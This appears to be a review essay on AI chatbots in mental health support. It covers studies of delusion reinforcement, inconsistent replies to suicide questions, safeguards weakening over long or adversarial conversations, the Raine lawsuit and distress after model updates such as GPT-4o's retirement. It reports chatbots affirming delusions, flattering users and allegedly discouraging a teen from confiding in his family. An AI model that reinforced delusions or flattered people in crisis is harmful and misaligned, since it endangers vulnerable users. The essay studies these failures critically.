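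*Lost in Delusion*, a preprint from June 2026, tests whether a delusion changes how a model responds to someone in danger. Its 30 simulated users are based on 40 reported cases in which chatbots reinforced delusions. Each user has two versions of the same 16-turn conversation, in which they grow more distressed until they mention harming themselves or someone else. Only one version includes a delusion, such as a belief that self-harm has a spiritual purpose.

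Of the six models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models that anyone can download did so in 53% to 61%.

Those three smaller models also offered less help when the user was delusional. At the most dangerous stage, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to professional or other support in 37.2% of its replies when the user had no delusion, but in only 8.3% when the user had one. The other three models intervened more often when the user was delusional, so not all LLMs fail this way.

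The smaller models did recognise the distress. When researchers had them assess the user before replying, all six models recognised at least moderate distress in 88% or more of the late messages, whether or not a delusion was involved. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar gap between labelling a crisis and responding to it. Here the gap seems to come from accepting the user's premise. The longer a model had gone along with a delusion, the less likely it was to intervene, whereas models that had gone along with an ordinary account of distress were slightly more likely to intervene. This is a correlation, and a model that is poor at intervening may also be poor at questioning a premise.

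There was also some sign of a trade-off between safety and warmth. Claude Haiku 4.5 was as safe as GPT-5.5, but an LLM judge rated it more dismissive of users' emotions (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2). Human raters often disagreed about dismissiveness, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, GPT-5.5 shows that a model can refuse to endorse a delusion without being as dismissive.

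### Changing the instructions

The researchers then tried seven changes to how the four weaker models prepared their replies. One was to have the model assess the user's distress first. In conversations without a delusion, this cut the odds of a more harmful reply to 0.36 times their previous level. In conversations with a delusion, it had almost no benefit, with the odds at about 0.97 times their previous level (0.36 × 2.69).

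Only one change significantly reduced support for the delusion itself. It had the model assess whether the user held delusional beliefs, then write itself a recommendation for how to respond before replying. The odds that a model would intervene in a delusional conversation also rose, from 0.43 to about 0.71 times the odds in the matched ordinary conversation, although this increase could be due to chance.

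This remedy depends on recognising delusions, which some of the models did badly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly found delusions in 62% of messages that had none. A separate, better classifier might solve this, but the study did not test one.

Simpler changes were less effective. A fixed safety instruction made interventions more likely but did not clearly reduce support for delusions. Having the model summarise the conversation before replying made interventions less likely, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. The comparisons are imperfect because the simulated users reacted to each new reply, so the conversations diverged.

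For OCD, Barkhuff suggests that a chatbot could stop answering a question the user keeps repeating, or pause a conversation that has lasted hours. Nobody in her sample had tested this systematically, but one person wrote that ChatGPT had stopped answering their requests for reassurance and would not give in. Another said it had encouraged their compulsions.

### Changing the training

Better training probably explains part of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. But OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so the comparison can't show which change helped. Adding more reasoning to GPT-5.4 made no clear difference.

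*Lost in Delusion* proposes training models on pairs of replies in which the better reply comforts the user without accepting the belief. Training on ordinary human ratings may not teach this, because raters tend to favour agreement. The preprint also cites research in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to confirm false beliefs. It offers its own conversations as possible training material but does not train a model on them.

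Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest a safeguard, separate from the model, that would detect the first concerning reply and rewrite it before the user sees it. Their experiment with rewritten replies supports the idea, but only for simulated users.

### Whether chatbots cause or worsen delusions

None of these tests shows that a chatbot has made anyone ill. They measure what models write, and a simulated user has no illness that could get worse. The 18 people in DelusionEval did report harm, but it had no comparison group of similar people who had not used a chatbot.

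The most serious evidence comes from individual cases. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 56-year-old former technology worker who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. In conversations he shared online, the chatbot appeared to support his belief that his mother had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him. In April 2025, police killed another man, previously diagnosed with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, after ChatGPT reportedly told him that he was right to be angry.

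Such cases have several possible explanations. A chatbot might start a delusion in someone who was well, or strengthen one that had already begun. The illness might also come first and cause the heavy use, since a person with mania sleeps less and has more time to talk, and someone who distrusts their family may have nobody else to talk to. A transcript that begins after the person became ill isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It can show that the chatbot agreed with a delusion, which makes it plausible that the agreement did harm, but not how the person would have fared without it.

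Text is also a poor guide to a person's mental state. Morrin points out that people in very different states can write similar messages, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. He wants researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they now feel about their belief and whether they would consider evidence against it, and then to track their sleep and behaviour. He also proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and, with patients' consent, link their transcripts to hospital admissions and other health records.

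That would help show how often such episodes occur and whether the delusion or the heavy chatbot use came first. To measure the effect of agreement itself, Morrin suggests supervised experiments that compare more and less sycophantic settings. Researchers could not ethically give a patient with psychosis a chatbot designed to agree with the delusion, but they could test whether a less agreeable version leads to better outcomes than the one people already use.

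## Inconsistent answers within and between conversations

A support tool's replies to the same message vary by chance between attempts, can get worse as a conversation grows, and can change with the model version or how the user accesses it. A test that detects one kind of variation can miss the others. For example, following whole conversations, as Morrin recommends, would reveal decline over many turns, but not whether a second attempt at the same conversation would have produced different replies.

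### The same question 100 times

A repeated question gets different answers mainly because of sampling, which means the model picks each word partly at random. Usually only the wording differs, but a different early word can sometimes turn a refusal into a direct answer. Turning the randomness down doesn't remove the problem completely, because servers process many users' messages together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which word scores highest.

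In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues wrote 30 suicide-related questions and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each one 100 times, as Petrova (2025) describes in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. The questions ranged from requests for statistics to requests for dangerous information. Before the test, 13 mental health clinicians rated the risk that a direct answer to each question would help someone harm themselves. Two researchers then read all 9,000 replies and recorded whether each one answered directly or deflected.

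| Clinicians' rating of the question | ChatGPT answered directly | Claude answered directly | Gemini answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| High risk | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high risk | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three chatbots handled the most dangerous questions as the clinicians would have wanted. Below that level, the clinicians' risk ratings made little difference. According to HealthDay, the chatbots were not significantly more or less likely to answer low-, medium- or high-risk questions directly than very low-risk ones. Compared with ChatGPT, Claude had about twice the odds of answering directly overall, and Gemini had less than a tenth. Since ChatGPT directly answered more of the high-risk questions than Claude did, Claude's higher overall odds must come from the low- and medium-risk questions.

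A figure such as 78% can result from two different problems. ChatGPT might have answered every high-risk question about four times in five, in which case two users asking the same thing could get opposite treatment. Or it might have answered most of the questions every time and refused the rest every time, in which case it would be consistent but would be choosing wrongly which questions to answer. In Petrova's examples, ChatGPT often gave facts about suicide methods but frequently declined to name online support resources, which suggests that the second problem explains at least part of the result. More training on clinicians' judgements, which McBain and colleagues recommend, could change which questions ChatGPT answers, while less random sampling would only make it apply its existing choices more consistently.

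The replies date from late 2024, so the percentages are for models that companies have since replaced. Each question was a single message in standard wording, and another panel of clinicians might have rated the questions differently.

A smaller, more recent test gives some idea of how much replies vary by chance. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two suicide-risk scenarios twice on ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, with randomness as low as each platform allowed. In 83 of 90 pairs of replies, raters reached the same verdict on whether the chatbot had recognised the risk. The runs agreed less often on when the chatbot first gave adequate advice about getting help, with the same timing in 14 of 18 pairs of runs. Small differences between replies can therefore add up, so that a user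 gets adequate advice a message or two later, or not at all.

### From one reply to fifty

Suppose that each reply is adequate with probability 0.98, and that failures are independent, so that one bad reply makes the next no more or less likely to be bad. The chance that 50 replies in a row are all adequate is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

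1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

A tool that looks nearly perfect one reply at a time would then fail about 64% of the people who send it 50 messages.

Real failures are not independent, because some people send much harder messages than others. Suppose 10% of users get an inadequate reply one time in five and everyone else never gets one. The average failure rate is still 2%, but only about 10% of users get an inadequate reply within 50 messages, and they get ten each on average. For the same average rate, differences between users always lower the share who get an inadequate reply within 50 messages below 64%. They also concentrate the failures on fewer people, who may well be the most ill.

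Failures cluster for other reasons too. A bad reply stays in the context window and influences the ones that follow, as the loops in SIM-VAIL showed. An update can introduce the same fault for every user on the same day. If the 2% comes from single-message tests, like most of the crisis tests described earlier, it may be too low for someone who has been talking for hours.

### Decline over a long conversation

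At the start of a session, the company's instructions may make up most of the text in the context window. After a few hundred messages they are a small part of it, and the rest includes the model's own earlier replies, whose style it tends to copy. Performance in general also drops as the input gets longer, which is known as context rot. SIM-VAIL and DelusionEval both found more worrying replies as the history grew, but neither tested clinicians on the same material.

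Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They took 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, and inserted them into eight transcripts. Five came from real psychotherapy and three were synthetic. A statement could appear at the beginning or after up to 200 speaker turns (roughly 100 exchanges with a chatbot, since each time one person speaks counts as a turn). Forty-nine LLMs and eight clinicians then had to decide whether the statement expressed suicidal thoughts.

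The researchers scored them with F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses).

Clinicians scored 0.86 on average, both at the start of a transcript and after 200 speaker turns. Someone would get that score, for example, by correctly flagging 86 of 100 suicidal statements and raising 14 false alarms. In every model family, scores fell as the transcript went on. Larger and newer models scored higher, but their scores also fell.

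Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models scored above the clinicians' average after 200 speaker turns. A model can be less steady than a clinician and still be more accurate throughout. For someone choosing a tool to screen messages, accuracy at the expected conversation length matters more than how quickly it falls. The rate of decline matters to a developer who tests only short conversations, because those tests will overstate the accuracy that long-term users get. A falling F1 score doesn't show whether the cause is misses or false alarms, and a miss is usually the worse mistake when a user is in danger.

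The team then tested 12 of the best models on conversations of up to 1,500 speaker turns with different kinds of content. The content of a conversation explained the decline better than its length alone. The largest drop came in adversarial transcripts, which are designed to draw a model away from its instructions.

Repeating the instructions in therapy transcripts raised the median F1 by 0.12, recovering 89% of what the models had lost. In adversarial transcripts, it raised the median by 0.08, recovering 38% of the loss. These results suggest that in an ordinary long conversation the models mostly keep the ability to recognise suicidal thoughts, but the original instruction loses its influence. In an adversarial conversation, the surrounding text seems to interfere with the instruction even when it has just been repeated.

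Repetition would be easy for companies to add because their software already assembles the whole input for every reply. But Kalinich and colleagues tested a yes-or-no judgement, and a model that recognises a crisis may still respond badly to it.

Liu and colleagues tested chatbots' replies and found that the form of a conversation can affect them within five messages. They wrote eight scenarios in which a user's risk of suicide rises from vague distress to an emergency. In one condition, the user's messages arrived one at a time in a running conversation. In another, each new message went into a fresh chat with all the user's earlier messages and an instruction to consider everything. The chatbots directed the user to suitable help in time in 12 of 24 running conversations, compared with 21 of 24 cases with the collected messages.

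The products differed widely, which the average doesn't show. Doubao responded in time in seven fewer of the eight scenarios with the running conversation than with the collected version, Gemini in three fewer, and ChatGPT in one more. Eight scenarios are too few to be sure about Gemini or ChatGPT. The two versions also differed in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of leaving out the chatbot's own replies.

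In running conversations, the chatbot's advice also became less urgent even though the user's danger had increased. This happened in 12 of 96 steps from one message to the next, compared with 5 of 96 with the collected messages. A test of only the final reply would miss this fault.

A company could imitate the collected version by having a second model read only the user's messages before each reply. In Liu and colleagues' four scenarios without suicide risk, chatbots identified such a risk in 13 of 60 replies to the collected version and 11 of 60 replies in running conversations, so the collected version seems to add few false alarms. Using the user's own words may be important, since *Lost in Delusion* found that models intervened less after writing a summary.

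### What OpenAI has acknowledged and changed

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, a chatbot correctly names a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

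According to Morrin, Microsoft had a similar problem in 2023, when it found that long conversations with its Bing chatbot were more likely to depart from the intended tone. It responded by temporarily limiting the length of sessions. A limit is a simple and sure way to keep conversations short, but it also cuts off people in the middle of something difficult. Morrin points to research that associates ending psychotherapy prematurely with worse outcomes, and to research on crisis lines, where an unplanned disconnection can interrupt a caller who is calming down.

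OpenAI chose to improve the model instead. In October 2025 it published a test of conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran to 40 turns. Morrin reports that the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the updated model is more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. That still allows a failure rate of nearly one in 20, although OpenAI chose difficult cases and most conversations are easier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further updates, published in May, that check for signs of risk emerging over time.

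### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

The family alleges that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and that it came to encourage his suicide. According to *Litigation Case Study*, by a nonprofit that advised the family's legal team, the Center for Humane Technology, ChatGPT allegedly mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also allegedly kept asking follow-up questions even as the number of self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. According to Fortune (2025), the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations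 were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of Adam's safety.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. The company also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using the chatbot.

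ChatGPT could have given 100 referrals and also the harmful replies that the family describes. By Morrin's account, Adam exchanged more than 3,000 messages with it about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, so 100 referrals would be about one for every 30 messages. If the allegation about the flags is correct, detection kept working as the conversations grew longer, and the failure was in how the product responded to what it detected. A better classifier would not have fixed that.

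No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate the Raines' case with 11 others against the company, a move OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned one judge to them. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that families were still litigating in San Francisco over whether the law could hold the company responsible.

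### One model by two routes

Researchers usually test chatbots through the API because it lets software send thousands of messages, but most people use the app or website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two for GPT-4o and GPT-5, using API versions that OpenAI provides to match the models in ChatGPT.

Another LLM, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who is open to unusual ideas. Each 20-turn conversation began with one of 14 messages about conspiracy theories, signs of mania and similar subjects. Each opening message was used with two models, each accessed in two ways, making 56 conversations. For the ChatGPT website, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours, rating the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total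 per turn.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API, but with 14 conversations for each combination, that difference could be due to chance. Testing only through the API would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Helpful behaviour rose about 17-fold through the API, but only by about a third in ChatGPT. Even in ChatGPT, though, harmful behaviour fell by more than two-thirds.

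In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. The later referrals are more useful to someone whose beliefs are becoming more extreme.

The same LLM can behave differently depending on how users reach it, if the company gives it different standing instructions, tools or filters for each route. OpenAI may also send a conversation to a different model partway through. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. A user who starts to describe a crisis may get a more careful model, but one with a different manner, and the change of tone could feel like rejection. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this routing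 operates when a developer calls GPT-4o through the API.

The direction and size of the gap between API and app results seem to depend on the behaviour being tested and on the product, as Steel and colleagues' audit also suggested of the product. Researchers therefore can't use a simple correction to estimate app results from API results.

The model version behind an API name can also change. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results for GPT-5 from early October 2025 with those of an earlier benchmark that had used the same 14 openings in August. The model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, but the balance had reversed by October under the same API name. That name ends in "latest", and OpenAI points it at whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. A company that builds a support app on such a name can therefore pass a safety test and then sell a different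 model without changing its code.

The audit is small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 for the overall scores. The test also used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't use stored memories, so people who talk to ChatGPT every day may get replies that neither route produced in this test.

### Testing for variation

Running each prompt once can't show how often a chatbot's replies fail. Even if a chatbot never gives a dangerous answer to a question in 100 attempts, its true failure rate for that question could still be as high as 3%, because a chatbot with that rate would get through 100 attempts without a failure about one time in 20. A far lower rate would still matter for a product with millions of users. Developers have the resources to run each prompt more times, and they should report the worst replies as well as the average.

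Repeating messages at the start of a conversation doesn't test how the chatbot answers them later, so testers also need to send the same messages after long histories. Those histories need to include more than neutral text, because Kalinich and colleagues found that content mattered more than length. A history in which the chatbot has already agreed with a delusion is a harder test than an equally long one about recipes.

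Testers also need to use the same product as the public, and to record the date as well as the model's name. Testing through the app is slow when someone has to copy every message, so Kirgis and colleagues ask companies to provide automated access that behaves as much like the app as possible. A company could also rerun a fixed set of tests whenever it changes the model, its instructions or its filters, and publish the results with the change. Outside researchers can't do this reliably because they often don't know about these changes.

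### Variation that users need

A support tool can be perfectly consistent and still be unsafe. In McBain and colleagues' study, ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988, the current US crisis line.

Users need some replies to differ. Someone who can't sleep before an exam needs different advice from someone who can't sleep after a death in the family, and a tool should respond more urgently as a person's danger increases. Tone, length and the choice of a calming exercise can also vary without harm. Decisions that don't depend on such details should stay the same, including whether to ask about suicide after a clear warning sign and whether to give out information about suicide methods.

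Testers can change one detail at a time and check whether the tool's decision changes. The decision should stay the same if the detail is irrelevant, such as the user's spelling, but change if it is relevant, such as a new plan to die that night. A tool that always sends the same hotline message would pass the first check but fail the second.

Random variation in answers can be especially harmful to users who are looking for permission. Suppose someone asks whether it is all right to stop taking their medication without telling their doctor, and the model says yes 20% of the time. If they generate five independent replies, the chance that at least one says yes is about 67%, and they may stop asking once they see it. For a few decisions of this kind, the software could save the tool's first answer and keep later replies consistent with it unless the user adds something new. That would only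 help if the first answer was right, so the company would have to check it more carefully than an ordinary reply.

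## Changes of personality after a model update

A companion's personality can change overnight even if its user has changed nothing. Its replies depend on the user's settings and chat history, but also on the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the company's instructions, and filters that can block or replace what the model writes. The company can change the weights, instructions or filters for every user at once.

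### Why the same character answers differently

Suppose the instructions describe an affectionate partner called Sam, and a user writes each evening that she is home from work. The old model opens its reply with some version of "I missed you" 60% of the time. The new model receives the same description and history, but its training favoured more restrained replies, so it greets her that way only 5% of the time. Over 20 evenings, she gets about one such greeting instead of about 12.

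Training rarely changes one trait alone, because the same weights produce every reply. A model trained to agree less often with delusions may also become less enthusiastic about someone's holiday. A new filter doesn't change the model but replaces some replies with a stock line, which looks to the user like a refusal from Sam. The change can also come partway through a conversation, as when ChatGPT routes a sensitive message to a different model.

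### Replika and the Italian order

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. Luka had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users everywhere. Characters that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject".

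Users did not know why this happened or how long it would last. Some described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and the Reddit forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. People without a subscription also said their Replika's personality had changed, so the update seems to have affected more than the feature it was meant to remove. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February return to their original Replika.

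The Italian case lasted much longer. The authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 and announced the decision that May. According to Garante privacy's *AI*, the authority's press release, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data by February 2023, and had no age checks even though it said it excluded minors. The authority also found Luka's newer age checks deficient. Luka's appeal was pending at the time. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the app was still banned in Italy in September 2026.

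These findings concern data and age checks, not whether adults may have erotic conversations with software. Luka chose to withdraw the feature from adults worldwide, although 20 days may have been too short to build a working age check.

### Measuring the reaction

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. The daily number of negative posts rose from about 23 before the update to 141 after it. Positive posts also increased, partly because users joked about the filter or reminisced, so the share of negative posts is a better measure. That share rose by 11 percentage points on average. It fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points around another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can easily explain the rise.

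Posts that mentioned mental health problems increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The software that labelled emotions made many mistakes. When the researchers read 100 posts it had classed as sad, they found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 tied it to the complete loss of the companion. It is not possible to tell from these figures, or from other forum evidence, how many users suffered or for how long.

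In a larger analysis later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas's team compared this update with the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Boles reports that, across 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. The rise for Replika is more than twice as large as in the earlier paper, so its size evidently depends on which posts researchers include and how they label them. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on Replika's forum and 15% on ChatGPT's mentioned mental health. De Freitas told Boles that he expects these users to react more strongly than average.

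De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 users of the AI companion Replika to imagine that various things they used or loved had ceased to exist, and to rate how much they would mourn each one on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, above a favourite brand (47) and every other product on the list, but below a pet (75). Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their favourite app as at losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more, which suggests that they were expressing more than annoyance at a worse product. The company's chief executive had helped to post the survey on its official channels, which probably attracted devoted users.

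The researchers argue that people mourn because of identity discontinuity, the feeling that something else has replaced the original companion. To test this, they asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected them, and others that it was unchanged. Half of each group also read that they could return to the old version. This table gives their average mourning scores.

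| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Participants were assigned at random, so the described coldness caused the higher scores. The option to return reduced mourning by about 12 points, but it was still more than twice as high as when nothing had changed. When the companion was unchanged, the same option made people slightly more uneasy, perhaps because it led them to suspect a hidden difference. Participants only imagined the update, so the experiment measures how people expect to feel, and they may cope better or worse with a real one.

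In a final experiment on improvements, imagining a companion with better language skills raised mourning from 14 to 21, and imagining one that could also love hundreds of other users at once raised it to 40. A company therefore cannot assume that users will welcome a change just because engineers consider it an upgrade.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. After protests, mainly from paying customers, OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

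The second removal was permanent. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had more personality and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is probably several hundred thousand people. The percentage is of all users, including free ones, although OpenAI had brought the model back for paying users. OpenAI soon retired a replacement too. GPT-5.1, which it had shaped in response to the complaints, left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

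Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but not the version that ChatGPT's users knew best. Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API model that tracked the one in ChatGPT, leaving a fixed version from November 2024 as the newest available. GPT-4o is due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

Two studies examined posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more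 likely to express grief or betrayal. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI made the change, a problem that is easier to fix than users' grief.

Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used an LLM to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. These posts came from only 6,270 accounts, and Lai's from 381, so both studies describe committed campaigners. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 found supporters still posting eight months after the retirement (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026).

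Many users called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, disputes in its title that the difference is one of empathy. A rater may give two replies the same mark for empathy even if only one sounds like the companion a user has talked to for a year, so an average score for warmth is weak evidence of whether an update has preserved a particular personality.

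### Companion shutdowns in China

In July 2026 many Chinese users lost their companions altogether. New rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July, ban virtual partners for minors and forbid companies to induce emotional dependence in anyone. On 3 July ByteDance told users of its Doubao assistant that the characters they had built would go offline on 15 July and that the data would stay available until 15 October. Alibaba gave Qwen users six days' notice before shutting down humanlike characters, and those users also lost their past conversations, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026).

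ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that Li Linlin, aged 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and never said goodbye. ByteDance directed users to another of its apps, but she said it was not the same. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten people about AI lovers like hers. A woman who runs a hotpot restaurant told her companion to wait for her to come home for dinner, and got an error saying the character had been deleted. A graduate student could not move her conversations to the new app because another user had created the character.

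### When the old version is unsafe

The case for replacing GPT-4o is strong because its successors reinforced delusions far less in both DelusionEval and Kirgis and colleagues' audit. Wu notes that OpenAI also listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. The people most attached to an agreeable model may be those its agreement harms most, so their wish to keep it is not enough reason to do so.

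But a safer model helps users only if they keep using it and can bear the change. Someone who relied on GPT-4o every night lost that support on a fixed date, whether or not it had ever harmed them. Namvarpour and colleagues found that restrictions helped some of the teenagers they studied stop using Character.AI. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) report that other young users called the app's ban on minors "absolute hell". No study has compared the harm that retiring a model prevents with the distress it causes.

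Companies also change models for reasons other than safety. The post-update blues that Ma and colleagues described followed routine updates. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that few people used the model and that it wanted to focus on newer ones. It kept selling GPT-4o through the API, where Kirgis and colleagues had found it more harmful than in ChatGPT. Urgent danger can justify an overnight change, but a company that changes a model for cost or convenience has time to prepare people and little excuse not to.

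### Notice and gradual transition

Giving notice takes little effort and gives users time to save conversations, tell a friend or therapist what is coming, and say goodbye, which Li could not do. It does not prevent distress. After OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the final retirement, posting under #keep4o reached its highest level. Negative posts rose less after GPT-5, which OpenAI had announced in advance, than after Replika's unannounced update, but this is weak evidence about the effect of notice because Replika's users more often had romantic relationships with the chatbot.

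A gradual transition would run both versions side by side, so that users could try the new one when they felt well and return to the old one when they were struggling. Paying users had roughly this arrangement during GPT-4o's six extra months, but nobody has tested whether it made the final removal easier for them. Changing one character in small, unannounced steps would be worse, because users would notice that something was wrong without knowing what. If the old version is dangerous, running both also exposes users to it for longer.

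### Old versions and portable characters

Of these remedies, letting users return to the old model has the best experimental support, though the experiments used only imagined updates. Luka could offer this option because the old Replika's main fault was that it could not reliably exclude children. The option is much less suitable when the old model has a dangerous flaw. Adding stricter filters to the old model would reduce the risk, but Replika's users felt that a filter alone had changed their companion.

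量子位 reports that some #keep4o campaigners want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without its training data or methods. OpenAI would then no longer have to keep the service running. But it could not withdraw the weights once published or make anyone add safeguards to them, and the people most eager to run them might be those most at risk.

Another approach is to treat the character as separate from the model, and move its description, sample conversations and saved facts to a new model. Many users already think this way. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who studied posts from five companion forums, quote a user who had partially "reincarnated" a companion on Gemini. The method fails for people like Rui's user, who think of the model itself as the companion, and it cannot reproduce habits of speech that nobody wrote down. To narrow the gap, a developer could replay old conversations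 through the new model and ask users to pick the reply that sounds like their companion, without telling them which model wrote each one. It could then adjust the new model's tone while keeping its refusal to endorse delusions. Companies would also have to decide who may move a character when one user created it and another fell in love with it.

### Support when a companion ends

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed they could restore their companion often kept trying. One repeatedly reloaded archived conversations, knowing that the character would "glitch, and die again". Those who saw the loss as final tended to look back on the relationship and move on. This pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers' summary lists repeated attempts at repair as a common response even among people who thought the loss was permanent. The pattern is compatible with the finding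 that an option to return reduces mourning, because a working option is different from a hope that the company might relent. Luka's users spent seven weeks not knowing whether they had a working option or only a hope.

A company should therefore say plainly whether a change is permanent, when it will happen and why. Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further, proposing companions with a lifespan that users know from the start and endings that direct people towards human relationships. They built mock-ups of these ideas but did not test them with users. A farewell from the character could provoke the kind of guilt that Laestadius and colleagues found among Replika users. A message in the company's own name, with a way to download conversations and a route to human support, would avoid making users feel responsible for a chatbot's supposed feelings. Volunteer moderators would also not have to find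 the hotline numbers themselves.

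## Remembering what users have said

A support tool can mishandle what a user has told it even if its model and persona stay the same for months. Replika's users complained that it forgot what they had said, but tools that remember can also cause problems. They may act on a fact that is no longer true, bring up something painful when the user only wants a recipe, or let an old remark distort the answer to a new question.

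### From a remark to a reply

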